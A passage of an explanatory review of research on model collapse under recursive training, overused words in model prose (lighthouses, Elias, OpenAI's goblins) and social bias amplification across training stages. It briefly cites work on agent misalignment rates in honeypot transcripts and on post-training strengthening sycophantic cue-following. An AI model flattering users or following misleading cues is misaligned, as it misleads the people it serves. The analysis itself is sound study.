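Companies train many models partly on generated text, and more of the web now comes from models too. Later models that learn only from an earlier model's output can lose variety, even if the earlier model copied its training data perfectly.

Suppose a model learns from 100 error handlers, 60 of which use `pass`, and then uses `pass` in each new handler with a probability of exactly 60%. If it writes 100 new handlers, 57 or 64 of them might use `pass` by chance. A second model trained only on those handlers would learn a rate of 57% or 64%, and a third model trained only on the second's output would have no tendency to return to 60%.

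Two handlers written by the second model match if both copy the same training example, which happens 1% of the time, or if they copy different examples that match. On average, the chance that two handlers differ therefore falls by 1% of its value each round, from 48% at the start to about 29% after 50 rounds and 18% after 100. Eventually, every handler in a chain is the same, either `pass` (in 60% of chains) or the logging call (in the other 40%). The average rate across many chains stays the same throughout.

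Rare cases disappear much sooner. If only one of the 100 original handlers retries the operation, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 100 will. After ten rounds, there is a more than 80% chance that this kind of handler has disappeared. In this simple example it can't come back, though a real model would usually still have a small probability of producing it.

A larger sample slows the process, while a low temperature speeds it up and pushes it in one direction. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds every round, so the share of `pass` rises from 60% to 69%, then to 84% and 96%. A case that starts at 1% falls to about 0.01% after one round. The bound on the collision ratio described earlier limits the loss of variety in one well-trained copy, but small losses can add up over many copies.

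In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that models trained repeatedly on generated text can gradually lose information about the original data. The paper made this problem widely known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that keeping the real data and adding generated data to it can prevent the collapse.

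The error handler example shows why this helps. If each new batch of 100 joins the original data, the first batch makes up 1/2 of the collection, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4. The loss of variety from each batch is proportional to the square of its share, so the losses are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of 1%, and so on. The total loss stays below 0.65%, however many batches are added.

Keeping the original data is less effective against a bias in one direction. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of `pass` in the growing collection would still reach 72% after three rounds and keep rising. This is much slower than the rise to 96%, because the original data dilutes the bias, but it doesn't remove it.

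### The human text makes a difference

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, examined how the original human text affects what happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models. They fine-tuned small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on posts from Twitter or Reddit, or on paragraphs from Wikipedia. In each of 20 generations, they added the latest model's output and fresh human text to a growing collection, then fine-tuned a new base model on a sample of it.

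On one set of tweets, quality and variety fell very little when a sixteenth of each new batch was model-generated. The losses grew as that share rose to a half, then levelled off. Both losses were large on one set of Reddit posts and small on another. On Wikipedia, the losses were largest at intermediate shares of generated text.

To find out why, Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 chains on 800 smaller groups of texts. Output tended to deteriorate more when the texts had more varied wording, and less when they had higher quality or more varied meaning. These are correlations, so something else associated with varied wording could be responsible. When they trained models on all three sites at once, each site's own text predicted most of the changes in the output for that site. Only 3 of the 21 significant relationships crossed from one site to another. Problems in one part of the web may therefore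 not spread easily to the rest, although broad misalignment shows that other patterns can cross between subjects.

The researchers also trained models on tweets by American senators, with different mixtures of left-wing and right-wing posts. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections both became more moderate. A moderately left-wing collection moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up on the left. These results look more like a pull towards a single point slightly left of centre than an exaggeration of whatever was most common, which should have made the strongly partisan collections more extreme. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer, which would also fit a pull towards the models' existing tendencies.

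### Gender bias in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether such loops strengthen stereotypes. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies that the previous round's model had generated.

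The model generated biographies in two ways. In one, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so on average only about half of each text was new. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones from the same profession. The researchers either kept training the same model or began each round with a fresh copy of the starting model. As a control, they also trained one model repeatedly on human-written biographies.

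The researchers mainly measure bias with the equal-opportunity gap. The model reads a biography and chooses between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, the researchers compare how often the model is right about men and about women, then combine the differences into one figure, in percentage points. A larger figure means more unequal treatment. Round 0 is the model trained once on human text.

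| Training | Biographies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Human | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Same model | Continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model | From examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Fresh copy | Continued | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh copy | From examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

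The gap widened in the first round in all four tests with generated text but not in the control, and this difference is good evidence of exaggeration. The evidence that the exaggeration compounds is weaker. With fresh copies and continued biographies, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. When the same model trained on biographies written from examples, the gap widened for two rounds and then shrank almost to its original size. By then, the model was choosing the right profession less often, so the smaller gap may only mean that it was making more mistakes about everyone.

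The change also varied by profession, which the overall figure doesn't show. When the same model trained on continued biographies, the gap in how well it recognised female and male nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women, and the gap for attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points in favour of men. But the large gap for pastors hardly changed, and a small one for surgeons disappeared.

The next table gives the other bias measures for the model that continued training throughout. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair of nearly identical sentences, and by how much. SoFA measures how much the likelihood of stereotyped statements varies with the gender they mention. The biography gap compares how easily the model predicts the text of women's and men's biographies, and is negative when men's are harder to predict.

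| Measure | Biographies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotype preferred (%) | Continued | 57.8 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 59.1 | 55.6 |
| | From examples | 57.8 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, likelihood gap | Continued | 2.93 | 3.33 | 3.23 | 3.86 | 3.73 | 4.05 |
| | From examples | 2.93 | 3.18 | 3.26 | 3.32 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| SoFA score | Continued | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
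| | From examples | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Biography gap | Continued | −0.093 | −0.097 | −0.102 | −0.104 | −0.106 | −0.106 |
| | From examples | −0.093 | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.103 | −0.106 | −0.106 |

The preference for stereotyped sentences did not increase steadily, and with continued biographies it ended slightly below where it started. The biography gap grew, but it also reached −0.103 after four extra rounds of training on human text, so most of its growth came from further training of any kind. The SoFA score doubled with continued biographies, and the likelihood gap on CrowS-Pairs rose with both kinds of text. The researchers give no results for the human-text control on either test, so generated text may not be the cause.

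Most of these measures changed less when each round began with a fresh copy. With continued biographies, the biography gap stayed between −0.090 and −0.094, the CrowS-Pairs likelihood gap ended at 2.98, the SoFA score rose unevenly to 0.66, and the preference for stereotyped sentences ended at 56.3%. With biographies written from examples, the SoFA score rose unevenly to 0.73 and the preference for stereotyped sentences ended at 61.6%.

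Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this conclusion, since the equal-opportunity gap widened by 2.7 to 4.3 points while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.6 points. Later rounds are harder to interpret because repeated training on biographies was enough to damage the control's general knowledge too. After four rounds, the control scored only 34.6% on MMLU, close to the 33.8% scored by the model trained on continued biographies. The researchers also point out that the model became better at predicting text, but they measured this on the text it had just trained on, which doesn't show that the model hadn't deteriorated in general.

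### From closed loops to real training

Both studies used small models and a few thousand to tens of thousands of texts per round. Companies use far more data, so their models are less likely to lose rare cases by chance. But more data doesn't correct a bias that pushes every model the same way, such as a low sampling temperature or a shared tendency toward familiar wording. The experiments with error handlers and biographies therefore probably exaggerate the risk from chance more than the risk from bias.

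Real training also differs from a chain in which each model learns from the one before. Text from many models mixes with human writing on the web, and people edit or discard what models write. People may also stop using a model that writes badly, as Kovač and colleagues point out. Developers choose what to train on, and they often generate text because they expect training on it to improve a model.

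Most of the training text in *Teaching Claude Why* came from Claude, yet it improved Claude's behaviour. The misalignment rate was 19% without Claude's rewriting step and close to zero with it. But a filter can only help if it can identify better text. When Kutasov and colleagues selected honeypot transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in ordinary training, the results were even worse than with a simple check that the assistant had behaved well. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of how an agent should act in those situations.

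## Tracing recurring words in model prose back to training

Some words appear far more often in model-written prose than in human prose. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for nearly every model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) calls an expression a verbal tic when it keeps recurring with little connection to what the passage needs. Anyone with a suitable sample of human writing can find a tic, but finding its cause is much harder when the training data is secret.

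Many explanations are therefore guesses. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that models picked up em dashes from markdown, a way of formatting plain text that is common on programmers' websites, and that post-training then made the dashes more frequent. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the "not X but Y" construction to preference training, but describes this as an inference because it compared finished assistants with people and did not examine a base model. Both ideas are plausible. For a few other habits, researchers have examined the training itself.

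### Lighthouse keepers named Elias

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by running five versions of a plain request, such as "Write a story," 1,000 times each on four models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of Olmo 3, whose training data is public.

A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a keeper in 48.1%. More than a quarter had a character called Elias. The researchers used a statistical cut-off to reduce the most common names, jobs and places to 11 words, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of these. Over half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

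To find where the models might have learned the 11 words, Hamilton and Mimno then searched 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, the web fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and the stories in its post-training data. The table gives occurrences per million words for seven of the words.

| Word | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories | All four models' stories | Olmo's stories |
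|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 | 714 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 198 | 272 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 96 | 0.9 |

"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels, and 46 times as common as in Olmo 3's post-training stories. But the second figure compares the output of four models with the training data of only one, and most of the Eliases came from Gemini. In the stories Olmo 3 itself wrote, "Elias" was 17 times as common as in its post-training stories, "Elara" was 61 times as common and "lighthouse" was 194 times as common.

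Amateur writers rarely use these words either. Among 272,600 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum, 235 mention a lighthouse and three mention the name Elara.

### Common material that the model ignored

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data (just under 4%) contained any of the 11 words. Fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons was among the main topics, and some stories had crude or sexual content. If training amplified whatever was most common, a plain request for a story should have produced fan fiction.

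The table shows the same thing on a smaller scale. "Mayor" was nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training stories, but Olmo wrote "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor". "Conductor" was less common in Olmo's writing than in any of the sources.

A narrower version of the idea is consistent with this evidence. A low temperature or a typicality bias sharpens the distribution, which favours the most common single option, though that option may still be rare. Suppose one name appears in 2% of stories and 98 others appear in 1% each. Raising these shares to the sixth power, as in the earlier example of preference training, would give the first name about 40% of the total. Sharpening could have made "Elara" the name Olmo uses most if it was initially only slightly more common than every other name.

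The three names in the table fit this pattern well. In the post-training stories, "Elara" was 2.0 times as common as "Elias", which was 2.4 times as common as "Mara". In Olmo's own stories, these ratios grew to 7.4 and 10.5, close to the original ratios raised to the power of 2.7. Three names are too few to prove anything, and Hamilton and Mimno don't report which other names were common in the data. The jobs don't fit, since "keeper" was rarer than "mayor" in the post-training stories and became much more common in Olmo's.

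Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would make gentler stories the safe choice, but they leave this for others to test.

The overall average may also be the wrong baseline, as it was in the earlier tutorial example. Stories about cartoon characters were probably written in response to requests for those characters, so a fairer comparison would use only the training stories written for requests as bare as those given to the model. Hamilton and Mimno didn't count these stories separately.

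### What the word counts leave open

Hamilton and Mimno suspect preference data in particular. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for instruction tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. In one dataset of 1,650 stories, the share was 20.4%. But instruction tuning used many more stories, so it still supplied about 2,100 that contained one of the words, while the two later stages together supplied fewer than 1,000.

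For preference training, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the chosen answers. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, the comparison would not have trained the model to favour lighthouses. They also used an automatic classifier to identify stories, and in a test, a quarter of the texts it labelled as fiction were something else.

Much of this post-training text came from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million answers by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. That might be why "Elara" was 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in the web fiction. If so, Olmo copied and amplified a pattern already present in other models' output, and the pattern originated in training data that nobody outside the companies that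 made those models can search.

The lighthouse study does not establish an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents, although *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes it as one. Only one of the four models has open data, and nobody has removed the 3,053 stories and retrained Olmo to see whether the lighthouses go away.

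### How goblins spread from one personality

OpenAI could examine its own training when ChatGPT began using the word "goblin" more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, while use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The company was not alarmed at first. After GPT-5.4 came out, mentions of the creatures, usually in metaphors, became hard to miss.

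ChatGPT lets users choose a personality. The prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The instructions explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training task that contained neither. One reward, intended to encourage the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI had rewarded playfulness without asking for goblins, and creature metaphors seem to have reliably earned higher scores.

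Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to the rest of the model's behaviour.

Figures from users' conversations look less uniform. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* lists the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 shown in OpenAI's chart. Mentions rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default, and they fell with Efficient and Professional. The last two presumably discourage whimsy, which might hide a habit the model had learned. But OpenAI doesn't explain how the gap between 64% and 3,881% fits with nearly equal growth during training.

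OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for later instruction tuning.
5. The model then produces the word even more readily.

The first three steps exaggerate the habit, and the transfer to other personalities spreads it. The last two steps would make it compound. OpenAI did find many examples with goblins and gremlins in the instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. The company doesn't say how much of the growth came from this recycling and how much directly from the reward.

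OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. A drop was expected because that personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions, so it doesn't show that the underlying habit had weakened. For future training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Users never had access to the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

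As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The instruction makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's request.

### The same model before and after post-training

Outsiders can't audit the rewards a company uses in training, but they can compare a base model with the assistant made from it. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and assistant versions of a small Llama model complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The assistant used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base model used it 4 times. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, an increase of 8,342%, though the base model used it only once or twice in the whole sample.

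The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves. Post-training had therefore moved the model's use of these words away from the human rate. A few were accidents of the sample, such as "radar", which was the subject of a handful of the abstracts.

Juzek and Ward tested their suspicion that raters like these words. They had the assistant write many versions of 50 abstracts and chose 30 pairs in which one version had many of these words and the other had few. The raters came mainly from African countries where English is widely used, because companies often recruit raters there. The raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

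By the formula for preference training given earlier, with β = 0.1, a model that learned even this small preference exactly would become 2.6 times as likely to write the first version as the second. That is still much smaller than the 29-fold rise in "underscore".

The preference itself is uncertain, however. Juzek and Ward report it as highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their other analysis allows for differences between raters and between abstracts, and gives a range of about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, so a taste for the word can't easily explain why its use increased the most. Llama's assistant had also gone through instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward doubt that this stage contributes to word overuse, but their comparison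 can't rule it out.

Olmo's developers publish a version of the model from each training stage, which allows a finer comparison. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human short stories between 40% and 90% of the way through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from two collections by non-professional writers. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories, with the human writers' own continuations as the baseline.

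| Measure | Human | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of topic shifts between sentences | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

Conflict was the most common of these three moods in the base model's continuations and the least common in the finished assistant's, so post-training doesn't always amplify the base model's strongest tendency. Writers often stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another, whereas the assistant moved between subjects in more even steps. The model's topic shifts became more even during instruction tuning and again during preference training, then changed little during reinforcement learning.

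Li and colleagues call this narrative flattening and reject the idea that post-training only tones down a base model that writes with too much emotion. They argue that the assistant ended up further than the base model from the human level of each emotion. Their figures don't support this. The gap between the model and the human writers shrank from about 27 percentage points to 12.5 for conflict and from 12 to 8 for surprise and curiosity, and it stayed at about 16 for neutral sentences. Three other model families also moved closer to the human writers. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together make up about 41% of the human sentences, and in a version of Qwen2.5 their share fell from 67.6% to 38.9%.

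The evidence on style is stronger. As post-training progressed, the model's style moved further from that of the human writers, and its stories became more alike. The human continuations differed sharply in style between *The New Yorker* and the other two collections (a divergence of up to 0.61), while the finished assistant's differed by at most 0.01 between collections. Even with up to 90% of a literary story in its context, the model finished it in much the same style as an amateur story, whereas a coding agent tends to follow the code around it.

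Li and colleagues describe these results as "geometry, not yet mechanism" because they know when the stories changed but not which data or rewards changed them. Their first step also changed the format of the request, since only the assistants received an instruction.

Karouzos and colleagues narrow this down with smaller Olmo models that went through the same three stages on different data. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety during instruction tuning and another 4% during preference training. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% and 23%. The same training step can therefore have very different effects, and the training examples seem to matter a great deal. However, the two versions aren't fully independent, because the direct-answer version started from an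 early stage of the reasoning version.

This complicates the lighthouse study's case against preference data, because the study used the reasoning version of Olmo, which had lost most of its variety before preference training began. But less variety doesn't necessarily mean more lighthouses, and nobody has counted lighthouses at each training stage, although the model versions needed to do so are public.

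The finished assistants wrote less varied stories than the base model, but an AI judge preferred the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time. The 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories from the base model and 2.6 from the assistants. Models that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

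### How much each method can prove

Counting words in training data works best for ruling sources out. "Elara" is so rare in novels and web fiction that Olmo can't have copied its rate of using the name from either. The counts are much weaker evidence that the remaining source is responsible, because a large collection will contain a few examples of almost anything a model writes.

Comparing versions of a model gives firmer evidence about when a word became common. Two versions of Olmo share the same pretraining, so a difference between them must come from later training or from how the researchers prompted them. But each training stage changes thousands of things at once, and a word may become more common only because it tends to accompany whatever the training rewarded.

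OpenAI's audit comes closest to establishing a cause. It identified a specific reward that favoured the habit and showed that the habit grew while the reward was in use. An outsider would have had trouble finding this. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an informal test that predates OpenAI's account, found that Codex's standing instructions changed the results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but not for earlier models. It took this as evidence against training with human feedback as the cause and leaned towards the idea that coding personas prompt the mentions of goblins.

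OpenAI has published only a summary of the audit, without the data or the size of the reward's effect. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the company doesn't report scoring the same answer with the creature replaced. It did remove the reward and filter the data, which is the right experiment, but it reports no results from a model trained after those changes. So far, none of the three methods provides evidence as strong as the experiments on insecure code and ethical advice, in which researchers changed the training examples and measured the effect.

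### Banning the favourite names

Once we know which words a model overuses, we can try forbidding them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried this with character names. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, each based on five simple pictures or the pictures' names. They then measured the collision probability described earlier, in this case the chance that two characters from a model's stories share a name. It averaged 7.3% when the models named characters freely.

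A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Giving each model a list of its own 20 most common names reduced the chance of a match to about 1.6%, but other names became more common. Gemma replaced Tiber with Hemlock. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters, began calling them Zorvath and Zephyrine, which made its output more repetitive. The share of characters with names found in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

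Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing one part makes another swell, and conclude that lists of forbidden names only displace the problem. That conclusion is too harsh, since repetition still fell by more than three-quarters. Matches among names outside the original favourites did rise, from about 0.3% to 1.4%, but much of that rise could be arithmetic. If the forbidden names had belonged to half of all characters, redistributing them proportionally among the remaining names would double each remaining name's share and quadruple the chance of a match, to about 1.1%. But this can't explain the turn towards invented names.

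Changing the weights had a similar result. A version of Gemma trained with *Antislop*'s method to avoid overused words used those words less but began to overuse others. When the researchers banned the new words, the model overused "Fitzwilliam" instead.

Choosing names separately and keeping count of them worked best. The model wrote each story with placeholders and then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. This alone cut the chance of a match to 0.8%. But the software kept no record of earlier stories, and one Qwen model still named 9% to 12% of its characters Elara. When the software also rejected any set with an overused name, matches fell to 0.4%, but the process used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual.

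These results suggest that deleting the 3,053 lighthouse stories from Olmo's training data might stop it from writing about lighthouses without making its stories much more varied. If post-training has taught a model to reuse a few story elements, it may start reusing different ones instead.

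## Do models exaggerate social and cognitive biases?

A model that draws nearly every engineer as a man, or advises against acting whenever a moral choice is hard, could do more harm than one that just overuses the name Elias. Many researchers say that generative models amplify such biases, but they use very different baselines, and in several studies they didn't examine the training data.

In the strict sense, bias amplification is the strength of an association in a model's output minus its strength in the training data. If women are 70% of the nurses in the data and 80% in the output, the amplification is 10 percentage points. If they are 60% in the output, the amplification is −10 points, which means the model has weakened the bias.

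### A measure from image labelling

The measure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied programs that label photographs, not generative models. One program identified the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training photographs of cooking and in 84% of the program's cooking labels for new photographs, an amplification of 18 points. The paper's summary reports the same result as a gap between women and men, which grew from about 33 points to 68. That rise is about twice as large because every point women gain is a point men lose.

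Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, amplification averaged 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any.

Labelling also encourages exaggeration that generation can avoid, because the program gives its single best guess for each photograph. If it can't make out the cook, it guesses the likelier sex every time. Suppose the cook is clear in half of the photographs and the program labels those correctly. It labels all the others "woman", so 83% of all its labels are "woman", close to the real result. Generating text by always taking the most likely token has the same effect. A model that sampled from its own probabilities would guess "woman" in 66% of the unclear cases and add no bias.

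### Comparing prompts with the wrong captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured bias amplification in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text and whose training images and captions are public. They used four plain prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations. For each occupation, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in training images whose captions named that occupation. On average, the share in the generated pictures was 12.6 percentage points further from an even split than the share in the training images.

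Most of this gap arose because the prompts and captions being compared were worded differently. The prompts never mentioned gender, but about 60% of the captions did, and caption writers mention it more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The table shows the effect for engineers.

| Images of engineers | Women | Model's apparent amplification |
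|---|---|---|
| All training images | 25% | 15 points |
| Training images whose captions state a gender | 40% | 30 points |
| Training images whose captions don't | 10% | 0 points |
| Generated images | 10% | – |

The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" resembles captions without a gender word. Women appeared in 10% of the images with such captions, and the model copied that rate. The overall figure of 25% also counts images with captions like "female engineer", which the prompt doesn't resemble. The earlier example of code in beginners' tutorials has the same structure.

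Leaving out captions with gender words lowered the average amplification across all the occupations to 8.7 points. Choosing captions worded like the prompts lowered it to 6.8, and doing both lowered it to about 4.4. Using the training captions themselves as prompts lowered it to 0.7, but that figure is too low because many of the captions specified a gender. For captions that didn't, the amplification was about 2 points.

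Some exaggeration may therefore be real, and how much depends on the prompt's wording. After both corrections, 1.1 points of exaggeration remained when the prompt asked for a face and 8.7 when it asked for a portrait. The corrections also don't help a user who asks for engineers and gets one woman in ten, but they do suggest a different remedy, rewriting the training captions to resemble what users type.

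Image models that take no prompt avoid the problem of matching captions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained such models on celebrity portraits and photographs of clothes, then checked how often dozens of features appeared in 10,000 generated images. The rates of clear-cut features shifted by an average of 0.7 points for portraits and 1 point for clothes. Features that come in degrees shifted by at least 3.3 points for portraits and 4.7 for clothes. Some of this larger shift probably came from the program that labelled the images, since slight changes can move many borderline images across its cut-off. The averages also count increases and decreases alike, so they don't show that common features became more common.

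As with text, the sampling method affects how biased a model's images are. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept a trained image model fixed and changed only its sampling settings. Some settings raised the bias and others lowered it. Researchers who test a model at only one setting therefore can't attribute the bias they find to training alone.

### Text models without the correction

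In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with its public training data. For 220 occupations, they counted male and female words in sentences that named the occupation. They then generated more than 3 million texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the engineer". The split between male and female words was on average 25 points from even in the training data and 35 points in the base model's output. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than male words in the training data.

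A low temperature can't explain the 10-point difference, because changing the sampling settings had almost no effect. The way the comparison was made may explain part of it. Thaler and colleagues counted all sentences that named an occupation, which would include any about a "female engineer" or an engineer's wife, but their prompts mentioned neither. They also discarded outputs that referred to both men and women. Seshadri and colleagues first made a similar comparison, then corrected it. Since a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 should roughly match its training data in each context, a mismatch between the prompts and the counted sentences seems at least as likely an explanation as exaggeration.

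More recent work on text models doesn't seem to have repeated the correction. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 versions of open models saved at different points in training. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining. From early on, the models tended to prefer the stereotypes whose words occurred together most often in their training text. This is good evidence that the biases come from the data. But the researchers used a rank correlation, which would be the same if the model had halved or doubled every association, so it can't distinguish copying from exaggeration.

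Yahia and colleagues also show that chance can affect measured bias. On one test of stereotypes, ten models that differed only in their random starting conditions had overall scores within 4 points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. If a single model appears to amplify a bias by that much, the cause could be chance in training.

### More women, but the same stereotypes

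Assistants often write about more women than their base models do, so post-training doesn't simply exaggerate the base model's biases. OLMo's base model leaned towards men, but after instruction tuning and preference training it over-represented women in most occupations. The average distance from an even split was then 25 points, the same as in the training data. A measure that ignores direction would therefore show no amplification, even though the bias had mostly reversed.

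In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tracked how the gender of characters in Olmo 3's writing changed across its training stages. They had the models write 9,600 short narratives about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state anyone's gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.8 times after preference training and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model had written about women half the time, the model after reinforcement learning would do so 76% of the time.

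The instruction-tuning data doesn't explain this. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A model that exaggerated this pattern would have written about fewer women. The source could be something the researchers didn't count, such as the names in the training stories.

Part of the first increase may also come from a difference in prompts, since the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. The three odds ratios have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the further rise after instruction tuning is uncertain.

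Stereotypes about particular jobs remained, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar pattern in other models, whose ranking of occupations was closer to people's ideas of which jobs are masculine or feminine than to the actual workforce. Post-training apparently raised the share of women in nearly every job but left the differences between jobs in place. This may be why Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changed little when they measured preferences between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

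Some other biases hardly appear until post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never followed the misleading cues that sway assistants. The base models' internal activity contained a faint trace of the bias, which post-training made three to five times as strong. Assistants may simply have become more responsive to instructions of any kind, an objection the paper considers. But together with Olmo 3's growing agreement with users, the result suggests that some biases come more from post-training than from the web.

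### Models as amplifiers of human bias

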